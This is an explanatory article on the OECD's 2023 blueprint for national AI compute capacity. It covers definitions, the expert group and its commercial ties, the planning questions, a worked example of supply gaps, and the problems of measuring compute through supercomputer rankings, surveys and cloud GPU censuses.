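# The OECD blueprint for national AI compute capacity (2023)

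## What is the OECD blueprint, and why was it written?

The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) is a policy paper about the computing power that countries need for artificial intelligence (AI). The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a group of mostly wealthy democracies that compare and coordinate their economic policies. Its staff and a group of outside experts wrote the paper for governments that had published national AI strategies without assessing whether they had the computing power to carry them out. The paper defines AI compute, reviews ways to measure it and lists questions for governments to use in planning it.

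The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy approved the blueprint on 23 December 2022. The OECD published it on 28 February 2023 as No. 350 in the series OECD Digital Economy Papers, and a version dated 12 June 2023 replaced one from that April. It is a working paper that offers guidance and binds no government. Governments committed themselves to the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, but they made no commitments when the blueprint came out. Lynch, who directed the Coalition for Networked Information, wrote in a notice to its members, *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial*, that the OECD paper was the first thinking he had seen on planning national AI compute as distinct from supercomputing for research.

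### What counts as AI compute

The expert group found no standard definition of AI compute, so it proposed a working one: "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that support specialised AI workloads "in an efficient manner". A stack consists of layers of chips, memory, storage, networking and software that work together. "Specialised" refers mainly to accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic AI needs. An ordinary central processing unit (CPU) handles all sorts of tasks, whereas a graphics processing unit (GPU) does many calculations at once, which suits modern neural networks. Current accelerators include NVIDIA's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. "Efficient" refers to running time and energy use.

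The OECD defines AI compute broadly enough to include both a data centre full of accelerators and a student's laptop, because users' needs differ so much. As the OECD acknowledges, this breadth means that these resources can't be added up in a single unit. The blueprint defines national AI compute capacity just as broadly, as all the resources that can support AI development and use towards a country's policy goals.

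AI systems use compute for two different tasks, training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, over many passes through a body of data until its outputs are good enough. Inference runs the finished model on new input, as when a phone's assistant answers a question. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, and also a lot of memory, so it usually happens on large central machines. But developers train a model only a few times, while users run it constantly, so the OECD expects inference to use the larger share of compute over a system's life. The two shares are close in the only split it reports, which comes from a large cloud company that did not want to be named. The company estimated that its business customers spent 3 to 4.5% of their computing budgets on training and 4 to 4.5% on inference.

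The hardware can sit in a data centre, a building that houses servers and their networks, where the owner uses it directly. Users can also reach data centres over the internet as a service, which is called the cloud. Computing can also happen "at the edge", on the phone, camera or vehicle itself. A "public cloud", despite its name, is a commercial service open to any paying customer. Strier (2021), in *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, distinguished it from a "sovereign cloud", which a state sponsors or subsidises.

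Engineers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the speed at which a machine performs them. The two connect through time, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use that connection to estimate how much compute went into a model:

operations performed = peak rate × time × share of the peak rate achieved

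At full speed, 1,000 accelerators with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would perform 8.64 × 10²³ FLOP in ten days (864,000 seconds). Real training runs lose time to memory and network delays, and Epoch AI estimates that large ones typically reach around 30 to 50% of peak. At 40%, the total would be about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A hundred of the same chips would take a hundred days to do the same amount of computation, if they also ran at 40% of peak.

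The OECD confuses a total with a rate when it describes how much computation modern models need for training, because it defines a "number of mathematical operations" as operations per second. The error matters because a training run requires a total number of operations, and a country's machines supply only so many per second. To judge whether the machines are sufficient, one also has to know how long the user is willing to wait and who else is waiting to use them.

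### The case for acting

The OECD begins by arguing that demand for compute has grown rapidly. It reports that the computation needed to train modern AI systems had multiplied by hundreds of thousands of times since 2012. That figure comes from a calculation that the AI company OpenAI published in 2018, about five years before the blueprint. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, for a total rise of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of computer chips, would have given a sevenfold rise. The OECD's other source, Sevilla and colleagues' *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), used data on more than 120 models and found a 10-billion-fold increase since 2010.

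Growth has since slowed from OpenAI's rate but remains steep. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

None of this by itself shows that any particular country is short of compute. A handful of companies train the largest models. A country that mostly uses models built elsewhere has to worry about compute for inference, and perhaps about the terms on which it can rent it. The growth figures are a good reason for a country to find out what compute it needs, but a weaker reason to buy more.

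The OECD's second argument is that policymakers gave less attention to hardware than to data, algorithms and skills. Keith Strier, an NVIDIA executive who chaired the OECD's task force on the subject, and the economist Saurabh Mishra had already tried to measure this in the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*. They surveyed forty national AI plans and found an average length of 23,202 words, of which 269 (1.2%) dealt with AI compute. By their own account the plans also covered education and the adoption of AI in public services, so they were wrong to describe the remaining 98.8% as "vision". Word counts are a crude guide to what a ministry is doing, but it is hard to specify a country's computing needs in 269 words, which is about a page. Mishra and Strier named France, Norway, India and Singapore as exceptions.

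Another concern is the compute divide, meaning unequal access to AI compute between countries, chiefly advanced and emerging economies, and within them, chiefly between companies and universities. The OECD fears that those without compute will miss out on building complex models and on the productivity gains that follow. The evidence for the domestic gap is fairly direct, since industry, rather than academia, was training a growing share of large models. The data slightly favour that result because models whose authors had both kinds of affiliation were counted as industry's. The OECD had much less evidence for the gap between countries. Supercomputer rankings were a rough proxy, but no one had measured AI compute by country, which was the reason for writing the paper.

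The blueprint's economic premise is more an assumption than a finding. The OECD calls sufficient compute "critical to capturing AI's full economic potential" but does not estimate how much growth a given amount of compute brings. Karine Perset, who ran the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, had been more careful two years earlier. In VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs*, she explained that if the task force managed to produce a single metric, economists could look for correlations between compute investment and other indicators, which they could hardly do without the data.

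### "No country has data"

The blueprint's best-known sentence exists in two versions. According to the abstract on the OECD's AI website, dated 28 February 2023, no country "has data on" its AI compute capacity, and none has a plan aimed specifically at it. According to the June 2023 document, no country has "sufficient data on" its capacity. One OECD web page carries both versions, the first in its abstract and the second in its key takeaways.

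The version without "sufficient" is false if even one government has any relevant figures, and the blueprint mentions a Canadian assessment of digital research infrastructure needs, launched in 2020, and a British review of compute from 2022. The later wording, with "sufficient", is much easier to defend but harder to test, because the OECD doesn't define how much would be enough.

The blueprint makes even milder versions of the claim elsewhere. The executive summary says "many countries" write AI strategies without fully assessing their compute, and the French abstract says countries often fail to determine whether they have enough. On national AI plans, the abstract says "no country", but the body says "few" plans include targeted initiatives for assessing compute. The OECD drew on its database of more than 800 AI policy initiatives, but it does not set out a country-by-country check. The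 blueprint supports little more than the claim that few governments had assessed their compute and none had done so thoroughly.

### From principles to paper

The project grew out of the AI Principles that the OECD adopted in May 2019. These recommend that governments foster access to digital infrastructure for AI, and they instruct the OECD's digital policy committee to develop ways of measuring progress. The OECD's concept note *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (October 2020) proposed a group on compute to help with both. The OECD's network of AI experts already had working groups on classifying AI systems, on trustworthy AI and on national policies.

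The Global Government Forum's *OECD audits global capacity to support government AI* (2021) reported that the OECD was recruiting members by late January 2021. Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI who was joining, told VentureBeat that compute was like electricity and oil, which would be hard to build policy around if no one measured them. The plan at that stage was to have a first framework by the autumn and to leave out military systems, edge devices and the public cloud. But the blueprint discusses commercial cloud services throughout, both as a source of compute and as something that makes compute harder to count.

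The task force became the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate. Between April 2021 and April 2022 it held eight meetings, interviewed more than 25 experts and ran a survey to define AI compute and decide what a measurement should cover. Its climate work produced a companion paper, the OECD's *Measuring the environmental impacts of artificial intelligence compute and applications* (2022), which came out three months before the blueprint and uses the same definition of AI compute. The companion paper separates the direct effects of compute, such as energy and water use, which are mostly harmful, from the effects of AI applications, which can be harmful or beneficial. In both papers, measurement was difficult because the same machines do AI and non-AI work, and hardly anyone records the split.

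### Who took part, and what they had to sell

When the blueprint appeared, the expert group had three co-chairs: Strier of NVIDIA, the leading seller of AI accelerators; Clark, by then a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic; and Tamsin Heath, a British government official. Celine Caira of the OECD led the drafting, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI who helped develop the formula above, contributed.

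The membership list in the OECD paper has 61 names: 25 under national delegations, 16 under business, 12 under civil society and academia, and the rest OECD staff and a consultant. The business group includes people from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Intel, IBM and Lenovo, and a second person from NVIDIA. The categories overlap somewhat. Jonathan Frankle, listed with the academics, held a Harvard post but was also chief scientist of MosaicML, a start-up whose faster training methods the blueprint cites as an example of good practice.

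There is some basis for the suspicion that people who sell compute wrote a paper telling governments to buy it. Mishra and Strier's Atlantic Council article, which came out before the blueprint, already contained the phrase "blind spot", the three questions for governments (how much compute they have, how much they need, how they compare with others) and the planning headings of capacity, effectiveness and resilience. Strier's employer stood to gain if finance ministries began to treat compute as infrastructure, like roads. The announcement of the Atlantic Council's *Event recap* discussion, in which he took part, said policymakers must include domestic AI compute capacity in "budget priorities".

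However, government delegates outnumbered business members in the group, OECD staff drafted the paper, and a committee of governments approved it. That approval carries some weight, although governments risk little by agreeing to a paper that obliges nobody to do anything. There was also a practical reason to include companies, since a few firms dominate the market and hold most of the data. Even with companies in the group, the OECD still describes figures on supply and demand as hard to get and, in some cases, commercially sensitive.

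Defenders can also point out that the blueprint treats renting from cloud companies as a legitimate choice and praises data-science laptops as a way to widen access, and doesn't push governments towards giant national supercomputers. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because cloud companies and computer makers were also in the group, and NVIDIA sells chips for supercomputers, cloud servers and laptops.

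A better defence is that the blueprint advises governments to measure supply and need before investing. A government that did so could find that it already has enough compute, or that it lacks the engineers to use more. Mishra and Strier themselves acknowledged that extra public investment might bring no extra public benefit where skills are missing. The commercial interest probably did more to put compute on the agenda than to determine what governments should conclude about it.

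## What does the blueprint tell a government to do?

The OECD wants each government to write a national AI compute plan that fits its AI strategy. The plan should establish how much AI compute the country has, how much it needs to meet the strategy's aims, and how it compares with other countries. To help officials do this, the blueprint provides 59 guiding questions under three dimensions (capacity, effectiveness and resilience) and six more on other matters such as access to data. It is closer to a checklist than a plan, because it leaves all 65 questions for governments to answer.

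### Capacity

In the blueprint, capacity covers both the availability and the use of compute. The OECD sets out a cycle in which a government takes stock of current supply and demand, estimates how both will change, and keeps monitoring them, because new applications and machines soon make the first assessment out of date.

The questions about current supply include how much of the country's general-purpose compute could run AI work, and whether all existing compute is available to users. A university may own a cluster that start-ups can't use. On current demand, officials should find out who uses and needs AI compute, and how this differs by industry. For the future, they should look at forecasts of new hardware and at emerging sectors that might need a lot of compute. As part of monitoring, they should ask what share of today's machines could become obsolete.

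The blueprint has thirteen questions about current supply and demand and only two about future demand. Yet a cluster that a government orders today will serve users for years, so future demand should largely determine its size.

The blueprint also conflates demand with need in the heading "Current demand: How much do we need?". Demand is what users would take at a given price, while need depends on what the government is trying to achieve. If a ministry made compute free, demand would jump, but the aims of the AI strategy would not change.

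The UK government (2025) ran into this difficulty in the evidence annex to its compute roadmap, a serious attempt to estimate a country's supply and demand. The annex measures compute in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, and one gigawatt can run about a million high-end GPUs. The consultancy McKinsey, which built the model, expects demand to rise from 1.8 GW in 2024 to 6.3 GW in 2030 in its medium scenario, but supply to reach only 3.3 GW, leaving a gap of 3 GW. The annex's headline gap of 5 GW compares the same supply with the highest demand scenario, 8.5 GW. These figures mostly project what companies and consumers will want if current trends continue. The public sector accounts for only 0.2 GW of the 2030 demand.

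The blueprint has no separate set of guiding questions on comparing countries. For *State of Compute Access* (2023), which calls the OECD's framework "high-level", the Tony Blair Institute commissioned an audit comparing 55 countries on 25 indicators. The United States had the most servers, with 29.3 million to China's 15.8 million, but Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland had the most per person. A country's rank therefore depends on whether servers are counted in total or per person, and no ranking can show how much compute a country needs.

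### Effectiveness

Effectiveness means making sure that good machines don't go to waste. The OECD divides it into people, policy, innovation and access. Under people, officials should check whether the country has enough workers who can run AI compute, and how their skills differ from AI skills in general. Setting up a cluster so that its chips, network and software work well together, for example, takes different skills from designing a model. The policy questions include whether regulations create needless red tape and whether to subsidise powerful laptops for students and researchers. The innovation questions include whether training programmes keep up with new technology. Access covers who can use existing compute, and whether cost or usage rights keep some groups out.

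In the OECD's survey, 108 people answered a question about barriers. Of these, 44% named cost as a top barrier, 20% named expertise and 13% named availability. The sample was small, and the OECD aimed the survey at people who already knew about AI compute. Even so, the ranking is relevant because a government can lower users' costs without building anything, by paying part of their cloud bills. The survey doesn't show whether this would help more than new machines.

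### Resilience

Resilience covers security, sovereignty and sustainability. The OECD suggests that compute could count as "sovereign" if it is subject to domestic law. Governments should consider the trade-offs between sourcing compute at home and abroad, whether they could find other suppliers after a global shock, and whether the electricity grid can support future needs sustainably.

Whether to use compute at home or abroad depends on the kind of work. Training can usually tolerate network delays of more than 100 milliseconds, according to the UK government, so developers can do much of it overseas. Defence work, sensitive health data and systems that must react in a fraction of a second are harder to move abroad.

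The question about sustainability is hard to answer. In the first version of its annex, the UK government (2025) estimated that AI compute would produce less than 0.05% of the country's projected emissions by 2035, which a ministry relying on that figure would have treated as negligible. The government later revised the estimate to 0.9 to 3.4% over ten years.

Mishra and Strier had been more definite about resilience in their earlier Atlantic Council article. They wanted every nation to have a continuity plan for AI compute, and possibly a strategic reserve, so that critical public research could continue during a disruption. The blueprint does not include the reserve.

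### Scaling up, scaling out and the country profiles

A government that decides to invest has to choose what sort of compute to pay for, and the OECD distinguishes two approaches. Scaling up means buying a few large systems that can train the most demanding models, for cutting-edge work in particular fields such as health or transport. Scaling out means buying many smaller systems so that more people can learn, experiment and do research. The OECD's examples of scaling out are Thailand and Indonesia, where universities have installed small AI clusters with government support.

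The OECD points out that ten supercomputers can't replace a single large machine with the same combined speed, because one job can't run across all ten. A large machine can more easily replace several small ones, since operators routinely divide it among many small jobs. A government that builds a large machine can therefore still widen access if it reserves time for students and small firms. Countries can also build both large and small systems. Thailand set up a national supercomputer centre in 2019.

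The OECD links cutting-edge work too closely to large systems. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital trained RETFound, a model that helps diagnose eye disease from retinal scans, on 8 to 16 GPUs in about a month, according to the UK government. That is a small cluster by current standards. The researchers had to lower the resolution of their images to fit their machines, so more compute would have helped, but they didn't need a national supercomputer.

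The OECD uses two imaginary countries to show how circumstances affect the choice. One is an emerging economy with good telecommunications, few data centres and low levels of education in science and engineering. It might look for ways to use compute from the global market, form partnerships to train its workers, and build a baseline of capacity. The other is an advanced economy with good telecommunications, plenty of data centres and a well-educated workforce. It might study how easily local businesses can access existing compute and "double down on existing investments".

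That last suggestion assumes what the plan is supposed to find out, since an advanced economy might discover that it already has enough compute. The profiles' list of background factors also omits electricity, although it appears later under resilience. The Tony Blair Institute found that countries with frequent power cuts did worse on most of the things that drive compute capacity, so a poorer country may have to improve its grid before it invests in accelerators.

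### A worked example

The following example is illustrative and is not the OECD's. Suppose a country has the use of 1,000 accelerators, which are busy 70% of the time. Some idle time is normal, because machines break down and jobs don't fit together neatly. A year has 8,760 hours, so the accelerators supply

1,000 × 8,760 × 0.70 ≈ 6.13 million accelerator-hours a year

Suppose a country has 1,000 accelerators that are in use 70% of the time, which supplies 6.13 million accelerator-hours a year. Its universities, companies and ministries need 8 million, so the gap is 1.87 million. If engineers then leave for better-paid work abroad and nobody can replace them, computing jobs crash and sit in queues, and use falls to 50%. The same 1,000 accelerators now supply 4.38 million hours, and the gap almost doubles to 3.62 million.

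| Case | Supply (million hours) | Gap (million hours) | Extra accelerators to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% use | 6.13 | 1.87 | 305 |
| 50% use | 4.38 | 3.62 | 827 |
| 70% use, without the third rented abroad | 4.09 | 3.91 | 638 |

The last column assumes that new accelerators would be busy for the same share of the time as the old ones. The UK government gives a price of up to £36,000 for an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. At that price, 305 accelerators would cost about £11 million and 827 about £30 million, excluding buildings, electricity and staff. If the government could get use back to 70% by spending less than the £19 million difference on engineers, it should do that before buying the additional 522 chips. A government that counted only hardware would miss this option, which is the best argument for including effectiveness in the framework.

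Next, suppose use is back at 70% but a third of the accelerators are rented from a foreign supplier. Users still get 6.13 million hours, so the gap stays at 1.87 million. But if the supplier stopped serving the country, users would lose about 2.04 million of their hours, and the gap would grow to 3.91 million.

How much this matters depends on how much of the work has to stay in the country. If 3 million hours a year involve defence or confidential health records, the 4.09 million domestic hours are enough. If the figure is 5 million, the country is 0.91 million domestic hours short, even while the foreign contract runs without interruption.

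A count of hours is also an incomplete measure of capacity. An hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one, and a job that needs 2,000 accelerators at once will not run on 1,000, however many hours are free.

### The six findings

Only one of the OECD's six closing findings is plainly a recommendation to governments. It is that they should take compute into account in their national AI policies, by reviewing what compute the country has and what its public and private sectors need.

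Two other recommendations mix advice with calls for research. The OECD wants countries to collect more data on compute using common standards, a job that also involves companies, academics and the OECD itself. It also wants workers to have access to training in AI compute, but asks for research into which skills are in short supply before anyone decides what to fund.

The remaining three findings are mainly calls for research. Policymakers need to know more about how much compute AI systems use, especially after training. They also need a way to separate AI compute from general-purpose compute in the figures, and a map of AI compute supply chains so that governments can plan for shortages. The findings as a whole give a government only a few concrete things to do, namely a review, some data collection and perhaps a training programme.

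### No targets and no test of value

A government could answer all 65 questions and still not know whether to buy any compute. The OECD sets no target for compute capacity and gives no weights for competing aims, such as when domestic compute is safer but foreign compute is cheaper. It proposes that governments track what compute costs, but offers no cost estimates for a plan and no method for comparing costs with benefits. The country in the worked example could close its gap by buying chips, renting them or hiring engineers. It could also leave the least valuable 1.87 million hours of work undone, but none of the guiding questions covers that option.

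A proper test would start with why private buyers don't already pay for the compute in question. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) lists several things that deter investors, including high entry costs, uncertain regulation and a lack of cloud expertise. It also notes that compute can raise productivity in other sectors, a benefit the investor may not be able to charge for, and that it can cause environmental harm and security risks. A government would have to estimate these effects for a particular purchase and compare the result with other uses of the money.

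That is hard, and even governments that go well beyond the blueprint can skip it. The UK government justifies public spending on compute by pointing to an "under-provision of public goods", and reports that applications for time on one publicly funded AI cluster exceeded supply by 350%. Its annex contains no ratio of benefits to costs. Compute is not a public good in the economist's sense, because when one researcher uses an hour of it, nobody else can use that hour, though open research done with it may be one. A long queue for subsidised compute shows that researchers want it, but not that the results are worth the price to taxpayers.

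Such a test would need to weigh critics' arguments against public spending on compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that governments should clear the backlogs in permits and grid connections that hold up data centres, rather than spend scarce money subsidising a lucrative industry. Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, argues that running models on domestic machines will almost always cost more than buying the service from abroad. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that private companies may capture most of the value of public compute, either by using the machines or by commercialising the research done on them.

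These objections don't rule out all public compute. Carnegie's is about subsidies to industry, so it has little bearing on a university cluster, and Leicht's is weaker for work that can't legally leave the country. A useful framework would help officials tell such cases apart. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* frames the problem as deciding what a government with a fixed budget should build at home, share with its neighbours, or buy. The OECD mentions domestic machines, international collaborations and commercial clouds, but gives no way to choose among them.

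The OECD calls its framework "preliminary" and stresses that needs vary from country to country, which is a good reason not to set common targets. A fixed number of accelerators per person would hardly suit both Thailand and the United States, and if the OECD chose a common set of weights, it would be making political choices that belong to governments.

The differences between countries are a much weaker reason for the blueprint not to offer a method for making decisions. Countries with very different traffic can use the same kind of cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to build a road. They put in different numbers and get different answers. The OECD could have set out the steps for compute, illustrated them with an invented country, and left the numbers to each government.

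Calling the framework preliminary was a fair defence in 2023, when few governments had the basic figures needed for a cost-benefit analysis, but that defence has weakened since. The OECD's *AI Compute* page still describes the expert group's task as helping to establish a "basic framework", and another OECD page describes countries as still studying how best to assess their needs and draw up plans. The main follow-up, described in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, maps where commercial cloud providers offer AI chips. This helps governments see what their country has, but they still have to find a method elsewhere for deciding how much to spend.

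## Why is national AI compute hard to measure, and how much is known now?

A government that follows the blueprint must first assess its AI compute, but in early 2023 there was no agreed way to do this for a whole country. Researchers have since made progress, mostly by counting something narrower than national compute.

### The obstacles

The OECD could not find a single unit for measuring AI compute. FLOP/s is a candidate because every chip has a peak speed, but hardware that excels at one type of task can do much worse at another, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a study of where cloud companies keep their AI chips. A sum of peak speeds also doesn't show whether the chips are connected well enough to work on one job.

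The OECD suggests two ways to measure national AI compute. A government could add up the measured performance of every AI system in the country, although the standard tests apply only under strict conditions. Or it could sort systems into broad classes, such as "leadership-class", and count the systems in each. Classes are easier to understand but less precise.

Even with a good unit of measurement, officials would have to separate AI from other computing. Google estimated that machine learning took less than 15% of its energy use in 2019–21. The unnamed cloud company that gave the OECD its split between training and inference estimated that AI took 7 to 10% of its business customers' computing budgets. About 60% of that AI spending went to machines with accelerators and 40% to machines that relied on CPUs. Counting only accelerators would therefore have missed 40% of those customers' AI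 spending, while counting all their computing would have overstated it at least tenfold. Both estimates predate the boom in generative AI, so the AI shares are probably much higher now.

The companies with the data needed to measure national AI compute mostly keep it private. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud providers, and none would or could say how many GPUs a provider had in any location. Public machines are easier to count. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. For company clusters, it lists only documented facilities and does not treat the result as a national total. Governments can require operators to disclose some of this information. Norway now makes data centre operators register and give basic details of their capabilities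 and workloads.

It is also unclear which machines belong to which country. The OECD asks whether compute is still "domestic" if a foreign company owns it or if it sits abroad, and expects countries to answer differently. The choice can change a country's count. All six companies in Lehdonvirta and colleagues' study are American or Chinese, so counting by ownership would give every other country zero, while counting by location would give Ireland two sites with GPUs.

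Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found the same problem across the wider AI industry. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but found only one position on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. They warn that neither a company's headquarters nor its presence on a country's territory is enough to show that the government has control. Shared machines are even harder to assign to a country. LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, is a joint project of European governments, so anyone counting national compute has to decide whether to credit all 11,912 of its GPUs to Finland.

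### The proposed indicators

The OECD listed possible indicators under eight headings: high-performance computing clusters, the compute demand of AI systems, skills, private cloud providers, national AI plans, public spending, private spending and supply chains. The list may be hard to find because the text says it is in Annex C, but its heading says Annex B. Two earlier annexes are both labelled A, so every later one is a letter behind.

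Some of the indicators would be very useful. If officials knew how busy their clusters were and what an hour of cloud compute cost, they could work out a shortfall like the one in the invented country above. Others have little to do with capacity, such as the number of times a national AI plan mentions compute initiatives, which a government could increase without adding any compute. Skills are on the list, but the international classification of occupations doesn't distinguish people who run AI compute from other IT staff.

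The OECD also reviewed 13 existing data sources and found that few were specific to AI. The sources also overlap. Tortoise Media's *Global AI Index* and Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index* both use the Top500 list of supercomputers in their infrastructure scores, so any agreement between the two rankings about a country is partly due to this shared data.

### What supercomputer rankings show

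The Top500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993 and comes out twice a year. Operators run a test called Linpack, in which the machine solves a set of linear equations, and submit its speed. The OECD used the November 2022 list to show how much depends on what one counts. China had 162 of the 500 machines (32%) and the United States 127 (25%). By measured performance, though, the United States had 44% of the total and China 11%. Dividing each country's share of performance by its number of machines gives the average:

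United States: 44% ÷ 127 ≈ 0.35% of total performance per machine

China: 11% ÷ 162 ≈ 0.07% of total performance per machine

The average American machine was therefore about five times as fast as the average Chinese one. A few very fast machines can raise an average a lot, and the United States had five of the ten fastest, including the fastest, Frontier. Japan had only 31 machines but 13% of total performance, which was more than China's share, and its average machine was faster than the average American one.

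Performance is a better measure than the number of machines, but it is still a poor proxy for AI compute. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, whereas developers train most large models with shorter ones, so a machine's Linpack score is a poor guide to its speed on AI work. Operators submit results voluntarily, and a country's total falls if they stop. The biggest problem is that the Top500 misses much of the compute used for AI. As Lehdonvirta and colleagues note, most scientific supercomputers were not designed for AI training, and companies built the recent generative models mainly on private clusters and in the public cloud.

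### Asking the users

The OECD's survey, which also supplied the figures on barriers to access, ran in March and April 2022. It drew 118 respondents, although fewer answered each question. (The OECD's main text calls all 118 responses complete, but its annex includes people who finished only part of the survey.)

Of the 78 people who answered whether their organisation measured its AI compute, 27% (about 21 people) said it did, 22% said it used some metrics irregularly, 31% said it did not and 20% didn't know. Of the 77 who answered whether they had trouble getting enough compute, 52% (about 40 people) said yes, 30% said no and 18% didn't know.

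The results are informative about those organisations but reveal almost nothing about countries. The survey targeted people with expertise, and 64% of respondents came from organisations with more than 250 staff. Canada supplied 14% of respondents, more than Asia, Africa and the United Kingdom combined. Africa supplied 2%, which is two or three people. About a third of the 118 respondents skipped the questions on measurement and access, perhaps because they did not know the answers. If so, the true share that measures compute would be even lower.

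### A census of the cloud

Lehdonvirta and colleagues looked only at which types of chip a customer could rent in each place, not at how many chips were there. This information is public because cloud companies have to tell customers what they can rent.

In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They listed every cloud region, which is a provider's cluster of data centres in one geographic area, and recorded whether it offered any of five NVIDIA GPUs. They found three of the five, the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100 from 2023. No provider offered the other two, which were versions NVIDIA had made for China to get around American export controls.

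They found 187 regions in 39 economies. Of these, 101 offered GPUs, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. The United States led in newer chips. It had 18 regions with A100s to China's nine, and eight of the world's nine regions with H100s. The ninth was in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted the world into three groups:

- The "Compute North" hosts A100s or H100s, which suit the training of advanced models. It has 17 members, including China and the United States.
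- The "Compute South" has only V100s, which are better suited to running finished models. Its 13 members include Brazil, Indonesia and, despite its wealth, Switzerland.
- The "Compute Desert" is everywhere else, including nine countries that had cloud regions but no GPUs in them.

Thirteen OECD countries were in the Compute North, and four (Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey) were in the Compute South. The other 21 members hosted no GPUs from these providers. The OECD, which treats the census as a pilot for its own work, also reports that its members hosted 101 regions, with or without GPUs. This is a separate count from the 101 GPU regions worldwide. Of the OECD regions, 52 had GPUs, according to the country figures in the census.

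The best chips were concentrated in a few places. Export controls explain China's shortage of them, but not Switzerland's. New chips may reach the American market first and spread later, in which case the gap should narrow. Alternatively, training may work best on a few very large sites, which developers can use from almost anywhere. In that case, providers built their biggest sites in the United States because the early demand was there, and had little reason to build similar ones elsewhere, so the gap could last. Older chips are more evenly spread because services such as voice assistants respond faster when the machine is near the user. One census can't show which explanation is right, but repeated censuses could.

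A country in the "Compute Desert" can still have AI compute. Finland was put there because its single cloud region had no GPUs, yet it hosts the LUMI supercomputer. Lehdonvirta and colleagues left out government machines and private clusters, along with specialised chips such as Google's TPUs, which they think are a significant fraction of all AI compute. They also measured where chips are located, although a ministry worried about access would care more about who can use them. A Belgian company, for example, could rent A100s in the Netherlands even though Belgium had none.

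They also could not see how many chips each region had. Their interviewees generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. If so, compute was more concentrated in the United States than the count of regions suggests.

### From regions to zones

The OECD adopted the method in October 2025, in a paper by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. The paper extends the count to nine providers, which together account for more than 70% of global public cloud spending, and is meant to include more types of chip.

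The OECD has since automated the collection and now publishes live data. Its software queries the providers' systems directly and records each availability zone, a part of a cloud region that contains one or more data centres. The methodology page lists seven providers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. The OECD plans to add others, including Huawei, which was in the 2023 census.

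The OECD sorts chips into four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train models, fine-tune them (adapt a finished model with further training) and run them. Tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run models, tier 3 chips can only run them, and tier 4 chips are unsuitable for AI. Each zone takes the tier of its best chip, and zones without GPUs form a separate category. The tiers are sometimes coarse or inconsistent. Tier 1 includes both NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, and its far newer B300, and the OECD lists Google's TPU v3 in both tier 1 and tier 2.

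Rating a zone by its best chip also hides its size. Suppose one country has a single zone with eight H100s and another has a single zone with 8,000. Both zones are in tier 1, so the two countries look identical on the OECD's indicators, with one tier 1 zone each and 100% of their zones in tier 1. But at the same speed per chip, the training run in the earlier example, which occupied 1,000 accelerators for ten days, would take 30 hours in the larger zone and almost three and a half years in the smaller one.

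Comparing percentages can even put countries in the wrong order. A third country might have twenty zones, ten with thousands of H100s each and ten with no GPUs. Only half its zones would be in tier 1, so it would appear to have less compute than the country with eight chips. The OECD acknowledges this limitation and says that providers don't disclose detailed capacity through these systems. It hopes to add estimates of energy use and data centre capacity.

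The OECD's article on the new method still reports country results from the 2023 pilot, and its explanation of the live data gives no country totals, so readers can easily mistake old figures for new ones. For example, *From Cloud to Country*, from the trade publication OODA Loop, attributes to the 2025 paper the finding that China and the United States host nearly half of AI-ready cloud regions, which matches the October 2023 count of 49 out of 101.

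Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that rate held throughout the three years since the census, quarterly sales of computing power would have risen about sixteenfold. A single country's capacity can also change quickly. Denmark had no cloud region in the census, but thirteen months later the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) described Gefion, a newly launched Danish supercomputer.

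### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD intended its cloud data to feed a broader ranking of countries, the *AI Index*. When planning the index, it promised to capture things that other indices missed, including AI compute. The OECD (2026) published the technical paper on the index in February.

The index has no headline score for compute. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) gives the index's five component scores for France and the United States, with 2024 as the reference year, and the medians for 38 countries, which do not include China. The component closest to compute is "enabling infrastructure", on which the United States scores 0.72, France 0.61 and the median country 0.49. These are relative scores on a common scale, so they show that France is above the median, but not how many accelerators it has or whether it has enough. They also do not show how much of France's 0.61 is due to compute.

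### Estimates from outside the OECD

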